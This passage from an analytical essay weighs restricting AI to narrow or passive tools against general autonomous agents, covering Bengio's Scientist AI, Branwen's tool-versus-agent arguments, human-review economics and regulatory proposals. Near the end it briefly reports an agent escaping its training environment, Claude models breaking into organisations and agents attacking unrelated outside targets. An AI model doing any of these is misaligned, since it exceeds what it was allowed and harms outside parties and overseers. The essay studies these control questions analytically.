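The loop may not be very reliable, since even rare mistakes add up over 720 runs. But the operator can improve it without changing the model, by trying several scaffolds and keeping the one that wins the most customers. The operator is then selecting for long-term results, which the developer had avoided doing. A developer who wants the deployed system to stay short-sighted must therefore also control what the scaffold stores, how long it runs and how operators choose between versions.

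### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio and colleagues try to build an AI with no goals rather than one with short-term goals. Their design includes a step that labels the training data, a neural network called the Predictor that gives the probability of any statement, and ordinary software that selects which answers to release.

The labelling separates claims from facts. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the training data record that the website said so on a certain date, which is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. A standard language model learns to continue text as its author would, and may pick up the author's goals. The Predictor instead has to explain why the author wrote the text, and must always consider the explanation that the claim is true.

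For example, suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Its manufacturer has a 95% chance of announcing that the drug works if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The announcement then raises the probability that the drug works only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or about 23%. The same claim from an independent trial, which has an 80% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, would raise the probability to 80%.

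The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of each statement given all the training data and a prior that favours simpler explanations. Calculating this exactly would mean weighing every possible causal model of the world, which is infeasible, so the network can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because its answers don't depend on the effects they will have, though those answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

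Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose a trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 10% chance of failure, most depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it announces 99%, they panic and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts match the odds they produce, but the outcome is easier to predict after a panic, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its announced forecasts could learn to start panics.

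The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the results of its own forecasts can enter only a later training run, as ordinary observations. When several forecasts would each be accurate once announced, the surrounding software chooses one using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. Developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how each version's predictions turned out after release. This would be a sacrifice for a company, because companies normally improve a product by keeping the version customers like best.

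Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a harm that people have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the software withholds the answer. But the Predictor is checking its own answers, so if it consistently underestimated the harm, it would let dangerous ones through.

### The safety bound

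Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount even with the guardrail in place. They group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

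R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the argument is about why C and R should be small. The full safety case rests on these assumptions:

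- The harm requires many coordinated errors, so very few Predictors with a given loss are dangerous.
- Training has no signal that points towards the dangerous ones, so it makes them more common only by accident.
- Nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the Predictor's answers towards harm.
- A perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This isn't guaranteed, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.

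Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a mental-health chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail. To seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the calculation that gives 10^−20,000 does, and errors in neural networks are often far from independent. KataGo repeatedly misjudged rings of stones because of a single weakness. If a Predictor had one systematic error about what harms vulnerable people, it might get all 10,000 messages wrong, and the share of such Predictors could be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

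Researchers cannot calculate R or C directly. They could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so even sampling the groups that matter most would be very hard.

The argument covers only danger that arises within the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, malicious queries, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, interactions among several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. These are large exclusions, because someone can easily combine a predictor with other services to make an agent.

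Bengio and colleagues report no working prototype. They give requirements for the labelling step but no finished algorithm. Their design requires training the Predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, which would make a competitive version expensive. They suggest that adapting an existing model could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy.

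### Different bets

Unlike a model-light system, Scientist AI needs a broad and accurate world model to recognise harm. It is supposed to be safe because it has no preference about the outcome. Deleting everything it knows about poisons would make it less able to help a poisoner, but also less able to recognise when an answer would help one. Narrow training is instead based on the assumption that a system can't do much damage in fields it knows nothing about. MONA allows a system to have both knowledge and goals, and relies on an overseer to judge each step.

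Combining these methods could undo some of their benefits. For example, an overseer using MONA might ask Scientist AI how useful each action will be. Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar arrangement for the loan task, in which a prediction market replaces the overseer's own forecast. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. A better predictor would make this more likely, unless the overseer asked a different question, such as whether people would object to the summary if they understood it.

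## The economic pull toward general and autonomous systems

Most of these methods have drawbacks, and a company that accepts them may lose customers to one that doesn't. This casts doubt on the restriction strategy's fourth premise, that developers will keep to the restriction despite the drawbacks.

Economic pressure for autonomy favours systems that act without waiting for a person, while pressure for generality favours a single system that can do many jobs. A system can have either property without the other, so a market could reward just one of them.

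### What customers want

The best-known argument that autonomous systems will prevail over tools is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Holden Karnofsky's case for tool AI. Branwen thinks people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful to them.

His first argument is that people usually want a result, and advice is only a step towards it. Someone who asks for a route wants to get somewhere and would prefer not to drive. Even excellent advice about a share price is of little use to a trader if the price will change in a few microseconds, so the trader would rather have a program that makes the trade.

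Branwen's example from industry is YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which also takes into account how a recommendation affects later viewing. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the switch YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". The company gained from this longer horizon even though the program still only displayed videos for people to choose from.

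He also questions whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is purely a tool. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic it measures. Google also presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that people use most. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection for Scientist AI because it can favour versions that influence people, even if no programmer intended it.

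Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

### The human-review limit

Suppose a person reviews every decision, and review takes a share h of the total time. If AI makes everything else s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

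1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a computer gains when they speed up one of its parts, also applies to AI work that needs review. If review takes half the time, output can at most double, however fast the AI is. If it takes 10%, output can rise at most tenfold.

| Share of time spent on review | Output if the rest is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
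|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A company gains more by removing the human reviewer as the AI gets faster. If review initially takes half the total time, removing it would double output. Once everything else runs 100 times as fast, removing it would multiply output by about 100. Branwen therefore finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm could not be profitable with many people in the loop.

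This limit on speed applies to a single chain of decisions. Ten reviewers can check ten loan applications at once, so a bank can increase its total output by hiring more reviewers. But there is a similar limit on cost. If review accounts for half the cost of a decision, using AI for everything else can't cut the cost by more than half.

Companies can raise this limit by reviewing only some decisions. If review takes half the time and a person checks one decision in ten, chosen at random, the maximum gain rises from 2 times to 20 times. But each harmful decision then has a 90% chance of going through unreviewed. Checking the most dangerous decisions first would be better, if the company can tell which ones they are.

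The pressure to remove people also varies between industries. It is strong in trading and cyberdefence, where a delay of seconds can decide the outcome. In a drug programme that takes ten years, removing a one-week review would save only about 0.2% of the time. Branwen's military example falls between the two. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the shortage is turning human control into a formality.

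### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Branwen's second argument is that a system which can choose actions will also learn and reason better. For example, suppose a system has to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material cracks. If it tests random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 tests. If it can choose each test, it will need only 10, because it can start at 500 degrees, see whether the material cracks, and halve the remaining range each time.

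He finds similar choices at every level of AI. A network can learn which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to study next. Other programs can learn to design the network. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it trained by playing against itself.

This is good evidence that choosing actions helps a system learn, but weaker evidence that the finished product has to be an agent. A network that chooses which words in a sentence to concentrate on is not acting in the world. A company could also let a system choose thousands of laboratory tests during training, then stop the training and sell a program that only answers questions about materials. The customer would get much of the benefit without an agent. However, a system that kept experimenting after release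 could continue to improve, while the frozen one would slowly go out of date.

Bengio blames reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act, for much of the misbehaviour in current models, so a tool trained this way might be less safe than its limited role suggests.

Branwen also expects agents to be more robust, because exploration takes them into situations that are missing from human data. A Go program trained only on human games can mishandle a ladder, a long chase that good players rarely play out because they can see how it will end. But exploration helps only with the situations the system happens to explore. KataGo learned by playing against itself and still misjudged rings of stones.

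### Are tools a special case of agents?

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so it can match a tool when other actions don't help and beat it when they do.

If the set of possible agents includes all possible tools, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. But a company has to find a good agent by training, and a larger set of possibilities can make that harder. Polynomials of degree 10 include every quadratic, for instance, but a quadratic made better predictions in Gigerenzer and Brighton's temperature example.

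Branwen recognises part of this problem. His proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. He also says that agents are harder to build and can require much more computation to train.

The proof leaves out the cost of mistakes. An agent that pays invoices might save $4 of a clerk's time on each one. But if it makes a $2,000 mistake on one invoice in 400, and the clerk would have caught those mistakes, they cost an average of $5 per invoice. That is more than the agent saves, so the company should keep the clerk.

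Tools and agents also differ in liability. An agent that can make payments but has learned not to might still empty a bank account after an unusual input, even if it behaved identically in every test to a tool that cannot make payments. An insurer would presumably charge for that possibility.

The superset argument still helps predict how the pressure will change. As agents make fewer mistakes, they should beat tools on more tasks, but we can't use the argument to predict how soon this will happen for any particular task.

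### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much an economy might lose by restricting AI to tools. It compares Tool World, where AI only assists people, with Agent World, where AI can replace them. Both scenarios start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045.

In Tool World, the economy's output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

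Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each agent is worth, from 1 to 10. If the agents did as much work as all the humans put together, effective labour would double and output would rise by 57%, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57.

AI also affects technology through research. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI agent does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs more and more research to keep technology growing at the same rate.

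The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has. Hardware gets 15% cheaper each year, until the price has fallen by 99%. Starting at a date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets each unit support more agents, which roughly represents AI helping to copy itself.

Many of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

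| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World therefore grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. RAND's summary and conclusion variously describe Agent World's GDP in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times Tool World's. The detailed results give an average ratio of 3.55.

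A few runs with explosive growth pull up even this figure. Growth of 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years produces an economy only about 2.1 times as large, and the median growth rates give about 1.7. Suppose that in one run the two worlds grow equally fast, and in another Agent World grows 7.6 points faster. The average gap is 3.8 points, but the GDP ratios are 1 and 4.2, which average 2.6. Some of Sytsma's runs are far more extreme, with Agent World's GDP hundreds or thousands of times larger. A ratio of about 1.7 is a better guide to a typical run.

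Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. This happens when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing hardware can support. Sytsma has so little evidence about this number that the highest value tried is 1,000 times the lowest.

The model assumes that agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without unemployment or unrest. It is meant to estimate the possible benefits of agents, so it doesn't show that their benefits exceed their risks.

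The model also builds the human bottleneck into Tool World, which is why Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. In the Tool World formula, AI raises output only by helping researchers improve technology. If an accountant used an AI tool to serve twice as many clients, the formula would not count the extra work. If tools doubled every worker's output by 2045, GDP would be 1.57 times as large even without extra investment, which would close most of the typical 1.7-fold gap between the two worlds.

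RAND's comparison also varies generality and autonomy together. AI in Agent World is both general and autonomous, while Tool World has narrow systems that assist people. A general system that only gives advice fits neither world, so we can't tell how much of the 3.8-point loss would come from restricting autonomy alone.

Other forecasts differ by far more than this. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found estimates of AI's effect on annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

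Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025 to make up for the growth lost up to 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is a modest price for society to pay to avoid a catastrophe, if the restriction would prevent one. But a company that deploys agents keeps most of the profit and would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, so it may have a strong incentive to use agents even when society would be better off without them.

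### General and specialised models on the same tasks

General systems can be cheaper to develop than many narrow ones. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each job, while a narrow system costs $10 million per job. The general model is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 111 jobs done. Branwen quotes a related argument from Nick Bostrom, who thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, partly because many of the tasks would change before the software was ready.

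Drexler reached the opposite conclusion. In Branwen's summary, he argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. One way to test this is to compare specialised and general models on the same tasks.

In medicine, the results conflict. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with specialised products for doctors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the version later published in *Nature Medicine*. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini scored 97.4%, while the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On realistic medical conversations, the best general model scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on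 real questions from doctors.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found nearly the reverse. They asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote which. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence to the general models on all five criteria. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

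The questions in this study came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company emailed the surveys to the doctors. This may have favoured OpenEvidence, which its developers had tuned for such users. But OpenEvidence also won on questions from an independent benchmark, although its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, by a smaller margin.

The two studies also measure different things. A busy doctor may not prefer the answer that matches an exam's scoring guide, and may prefer one that is wrong. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health.

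In other sciences, the best general models usually outperform specialised ones. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, tested models on 204 written problems from astronomy competitions. AstroSage, a specialised model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size. Specialised training seems to have helped, but a newer general model with only 20 billion parameters did about as well as AstroSage, and GPT-5.5, also a general model, scored 0.71.

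*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests whether models can combine scientific knowledge with images of experimental evidence, found an average accuracy of 25.0% for four science-specialised models and 37.3% for 24 general ones. Comparisons like this don't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model size and age, because companies spend much more on their leading general models and replace them more often.

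Comparing a model before and after specialisation is more informative, and the results vary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Llama model with extra medical training understood medical jargon worse than its general counterpart and was more overconfident. In contrast, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, gave a small open model extra training in materials science. Its score on problems from current research rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, about the same as the 53.7% of GPT-6-Astra, the strongest general model they tested. They also built the benchmark and used it to guide the training, so the gain on other materials problems may be smaller.

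The materials model is also still general in the sense that matters for safety. Its average performance on general benchmarks didn't fall, so it presumably kept whatever dangerous skills it had. A company can therefore sell a specialist product that is still a general system, so strong demand for medical or scientific products wouldn't show that customers will accept systems with no ability outside their field.

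### Where narrow systems lead

Some narrow systems are better than anything else in their fields. The best-known is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures but can't write an email or buy anything. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Hurricane forecasting is a more recent case. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the company's weather model can give an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September the model had predicted the paths of that year's storms in both the Atlantic and the Pacific better than any other public model and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Forecasters increasingly use AI models, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), so this is a narrow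 tool with a practical use.

Predicting protein structures and forecasting storms probably suit narrow systems because researchers have large collections of measurements in a consistent format, and general knowledge, such as how to write a contract, is of little use. Both tasks also have checkable results and no opponent. Running a business or writing software for a new customer is different because the important information is in ordinary language and the task keeps changing.

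These successes are good evidence that restricted systems can be valuable, but weaker evidence that companies will be satisfied with them. Google DeepMind develops general Gemini models alongside its weather model, which it has made open source. An accurate hurricane warning can save many lives, but the model's developer may find it hard to charge the people who benefit. A general model that does office work can bring in more money even if each use does less good.

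Cost can favour narrow systems too. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained small language models to identify relationships in text, such as which company employs a person. They rivalled leading general models that were given no examples, at a much lower cost. Models trained only on general text or only on literary text scored two to three percentage points higher than models trained on both. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that medical models were well behind the best general ones, but some did well for their size. A medical model with 27 billion parameters scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both scores were poor.

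A small specialized model pays for itself only if people use it enough. If it costs $200,000 to develop and saves one cent per document over a general model, the company breaks even after 20 million documents. A large bank might process that many in a few months, while a law firm might never. Narrow systems would then handle the most common and stable tasks, and general systems would handle the huge number of less common ones.

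### Market evidence and the cost of long runs

The market for medical AI shows that a specialised product that only gives advice can attract many customers. Spichak reports that more than 80% of doctors use AI in their practice, and that an estimated 40% use OpenEvidence, according to the company. Feng and colleagues put OpenEvidence's traffic at more than a million questions a day. Doctors are legally responsible for their patients, which gives them a reason to make the final decision themselves. But many hospitals are also introducing chatbots built on general models, so the market hasn't settled on specialised ones.

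Demand for autonomy is harder to measure. An AI company's total revenue is a poor guide because subscriptions often include both a chatbot and a coding agent. The number of people who have tried an agent is weak evidence of how long they let it work without supervision.

The economics of long tasks give some idea of what customers will pay for. Small errors build up over a long task, so an agent may need several attempts, and someone usually has to check each one. Suppose a human worker costs $100 an hour. For each hour the human would have worked, an agent costs $20 in computing and another $20 in checking, since checking an attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task. Suppose also that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, fails at a constant rate, and starts again after each failure.

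| Length of task for a human | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts | Cost with the agent | Cost with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 71% | 1.4 | $280 | $500 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 2 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | 25% | 4 | $3,200 | $2,000 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16 | $25,600 | $4,000 |

Under these assumptions, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 13 hours. If computing were free, the limit would rise to about 23 hours, because the company would still have to pay the reviewers. Doubling the agent's time horizon, so that it had an even chance of completing a 20-hour task, would raise the limit slightly more, to about 26 hours.

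Automatic checks help too. If software tests replaced the human reviewer at no cost, the limit would again be about 23 hours. This may be one reason programming was an early market for agents. In law or business strategy, where a person has to judge the result, long runs will become profitable later.

The table's cost estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. An agent that gets through the difficult early part of a task may be less likely to fail later, and a reviewer can often ask for a correction instead of a new attempt. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure.

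A company can also divide a long task into parts and have a person check each one. If the 40-hour task consists of four separate ten-hour parts, the agent can complete them for $800 each, or $3,200 in total, which is less than the human's $4,000 and far less than the cost of an unbroken run. At this level of reliability, keeping runs short and having people check them saves money, whether or not the company cares about safety.

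That can change as agents improve. Suppose each check costs $200 regardless of the run's length, because the reviewer spends most of the time getting to know the project. With the original agent, an unbroken 40-hour run costs $16,000 on average, and splitting it into four checked parts reduces that to $3,200. With an agent that has an even chance of completing a 100-hour task, the unbroken run costs about $1,320 and the four checked parts about $1,715. Keeping the three extra checks would then cost the company about $400 more per 40-hour task.

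## Whether rules and agreements could hold the restriction

A company that keeps paying for such checks can lose customers to a rival that drops them. This is a collective-action problem, because each developer gains by breaking a limit that all would prefer everyone to observe. The restriction strategy's fourth premise therefore depends on whether rules or agreements can make breaking it unprofitable.

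### Two firms and a limit

Suppose two firms agree not to build general, autonomous systems. If both comply, each earns $10 billion. If only one breaks the agreement, it earns $15 billion and its rival earns $4 billion. If both break it, each earns $6 billion. The table shows one firm's payoff, in billions of dollars, under three sets of conditions.

| The firm | Its rival | No penalty | Expected penalty of 6 | Shared risk of disaster |
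|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | Keeps it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Breaks it | Keeps it | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Keeps it | Breaks it | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 6 | 0 | −1.2 |

Without a penalty, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, so both break it and earn 6 instead of 10.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. It has to exceed $5 billion, the gain from being the only cheat, to protect the limit. If a regulator catches half of all violations, a fine of just over $10 billion is enough. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $100 billion, which the firm may be unable to pay. With an expected penalty of only $3 billion, a firm would still gain by breaking the limit if its rival kept it ($12 billion against $10 billion), but not if its rival had already broken it ($3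 billion against $4 billion), so one firm would probably cheat.

The last column replaces the fine with the risk that an unrestricted system causes a disaster costing each firm $60 billion. The chance is 10% if one firm builds an unrestricted system and 12% if both do. Neither firm now gains by breaking the limit first, but each would still follow if the other did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the two systems' failures were independent, the chance of disaster with both would be 19%, and a firm would do better to keep to the limit even after its rival had broken it.

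Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that rival countries may be in a stag hunt. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country therefore has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but otherwise rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. He warns that a country that assumes its rival will cheat can cause it to cheat.

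This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires the players to agree about the danger. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at 5% instead of 10% expects 12 from breaking the limit alone, so it does, and its more cautious rival then has a reason to follow.

### Aguirre's caps and liability

Anthony Aguirre's proposal forbids systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, but permits those with only one or two of these properties. A self-driving car could be autonomous because it is narrow, and a scientific adviser could be general and very capable as long as it didn't act. He would enforce this mainly through limits on computation and through liability.

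His caps start at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Keep The Future Human describes how an international agency could lower the training limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it for systems with provable safety guarantees. Chips could help enforce the caps, for example by reporting their location or stopping unless a regulator renews their licence.

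Keep The Future Human proposes liability rules that would treat building or running a system with all three properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Victims would not have to prove fault and could recover the full cost from any of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal and even criminal liability for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply to "weak" AI, roughly AI below the level of human experts, and to models that use at most a tenth of the permitted computation.

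In the two-firm example, liability works like a penalty that grows with the harm. This should work for harms a company can pay for. But a company worth $100 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster has no financial reason to care about nine tenths of the damage. Aguirre accepts that liability alone can't prevent large-scale disasters, and wants licensing as well. The caps also help because a regulator can enforce them before anyone gets hurt.

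The size of the penalties needed depends on how much companies lose by obeying. Carlsmith suspects that Aguirre underestimates what people would give up by relying on tool AI, and the estimates of the economic gains from agents support that suspicion.

### Would states restrain themselves?

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking a limit. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, that self-interest could be enough to make them keep to it. The essay criticised the "entente" strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to get other countries to comply.

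Tegmark objects that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the winner of the race would lose control too. He argues that each government should therefore forbid such systems at home for its own security, much as it sets safety standards for medicines, and use tool AI for its economic and military benefits instead. The United States and China could then press other countries to do the same. Keep The Future Human makes a similar case and recommends an Apollo-style national programme to build secure and controllable AI.

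This argument has the considerable advantage of working even when rivals don't trust each other, but their leaders must believe that they would lose control. A general who thinks that agents will win the next cyberwar, and that his engineers can stop just short of the dangerous level, will not see tool AI as an adequate substitute.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but he doesn't rely on self-interest alone. He proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then setting common standards among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments while accounting for the difficulty of verification. Anthropic has committed to admitting the evaluators. Some coordination between companies would need government support to be legal, presumably because competition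 law restricts agreements between rivals.

### Limiting capability instead

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also describes continued progress towards smarter AI as imperative. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

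The proposal would allow general agents below the threshold, and above it once the safeguards were good enough. Aguirre would also allow weak general agents. The two proposals differ mainly over very capable systems, which Aguirre would keep narrow or passive unless someone could prove them controllable.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, and Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends using it to compare developers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as losses, the logarithms of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these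 are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that each company measures the loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. The companies could fix this by agreeing on a common test. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a cap on perplexity would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures. Adding a scaffold doesn't change a model's perplexity either.

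Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Because their proposal names no checker or penalty, it is closer to the table's first column than to its second.

Some evidence suggests that a company will hold back alone. When one of OpenAI's agents got out of its training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". But a company can also weaken a limit it sets for itself. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. The news came shortly after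 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. Bilge writes for a campaign group, and OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere. Still, it is hard to trust a limit when the company that decides when it applies would profit from breaking it.

### The case against a special restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs limits of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and businesses to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

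They therefore recommend resilience, meaning that society should prepare to withstand and recover from failures. They oppose drastic measures to stop superintelligence because they think such measures will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In their view, ordinary institutions can keep people in control without a ban on general systems.

Slow adoption gives hospitals, courts and employers time to adjust, but it offers less protection from accidents that happen before adoption. The Claude models that broke into real organisations were doing exercises inside Anthropic. Amodei describes a worse incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to the alternatives. A government might accept their forecast and still want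 protection against a 5% chance that it is wrong.

### What a regulator can measure

A ban on general agents needs legal definitions of "general" and "agent". Computer scientists disagree about what an agent is, and generality is at least as hard to define. If a law counted a model as general when it passed 80 of 100 specified tests, a company could avoid the ban by training the model to fail 21 of them. A specialised model that kept its general abilities, like the one for materials science, would also be hard to classify.

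Lawmakers can avoid some of this by regulating observable behaviour, such as running for more than a day without human approval or spending money. Aguirre's liability rules also help by making developers show that they qualify for an exemption. A company with a borderline system then has to either prove its case or accept greater liability.

Scaffolds are a bigger problem because a customer can use one to turn a permitted adviser into an agent, as the online shop's employee did with a simple loop. Aguirre's limit on running speed would not stop this. If a model needs 10^12 operations to produce a token, a cap of 10^20 operations per second would let a million copies write 100 tokens a second each. A company that hosts the model could notice the loop and shut it down, and liability would give it a reason to.

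Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run copies privately and, as Keep The Future Human points out, usually remove the safeguards. Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers can release. Such limits could prevent future releases, but they can't recall models people already have.

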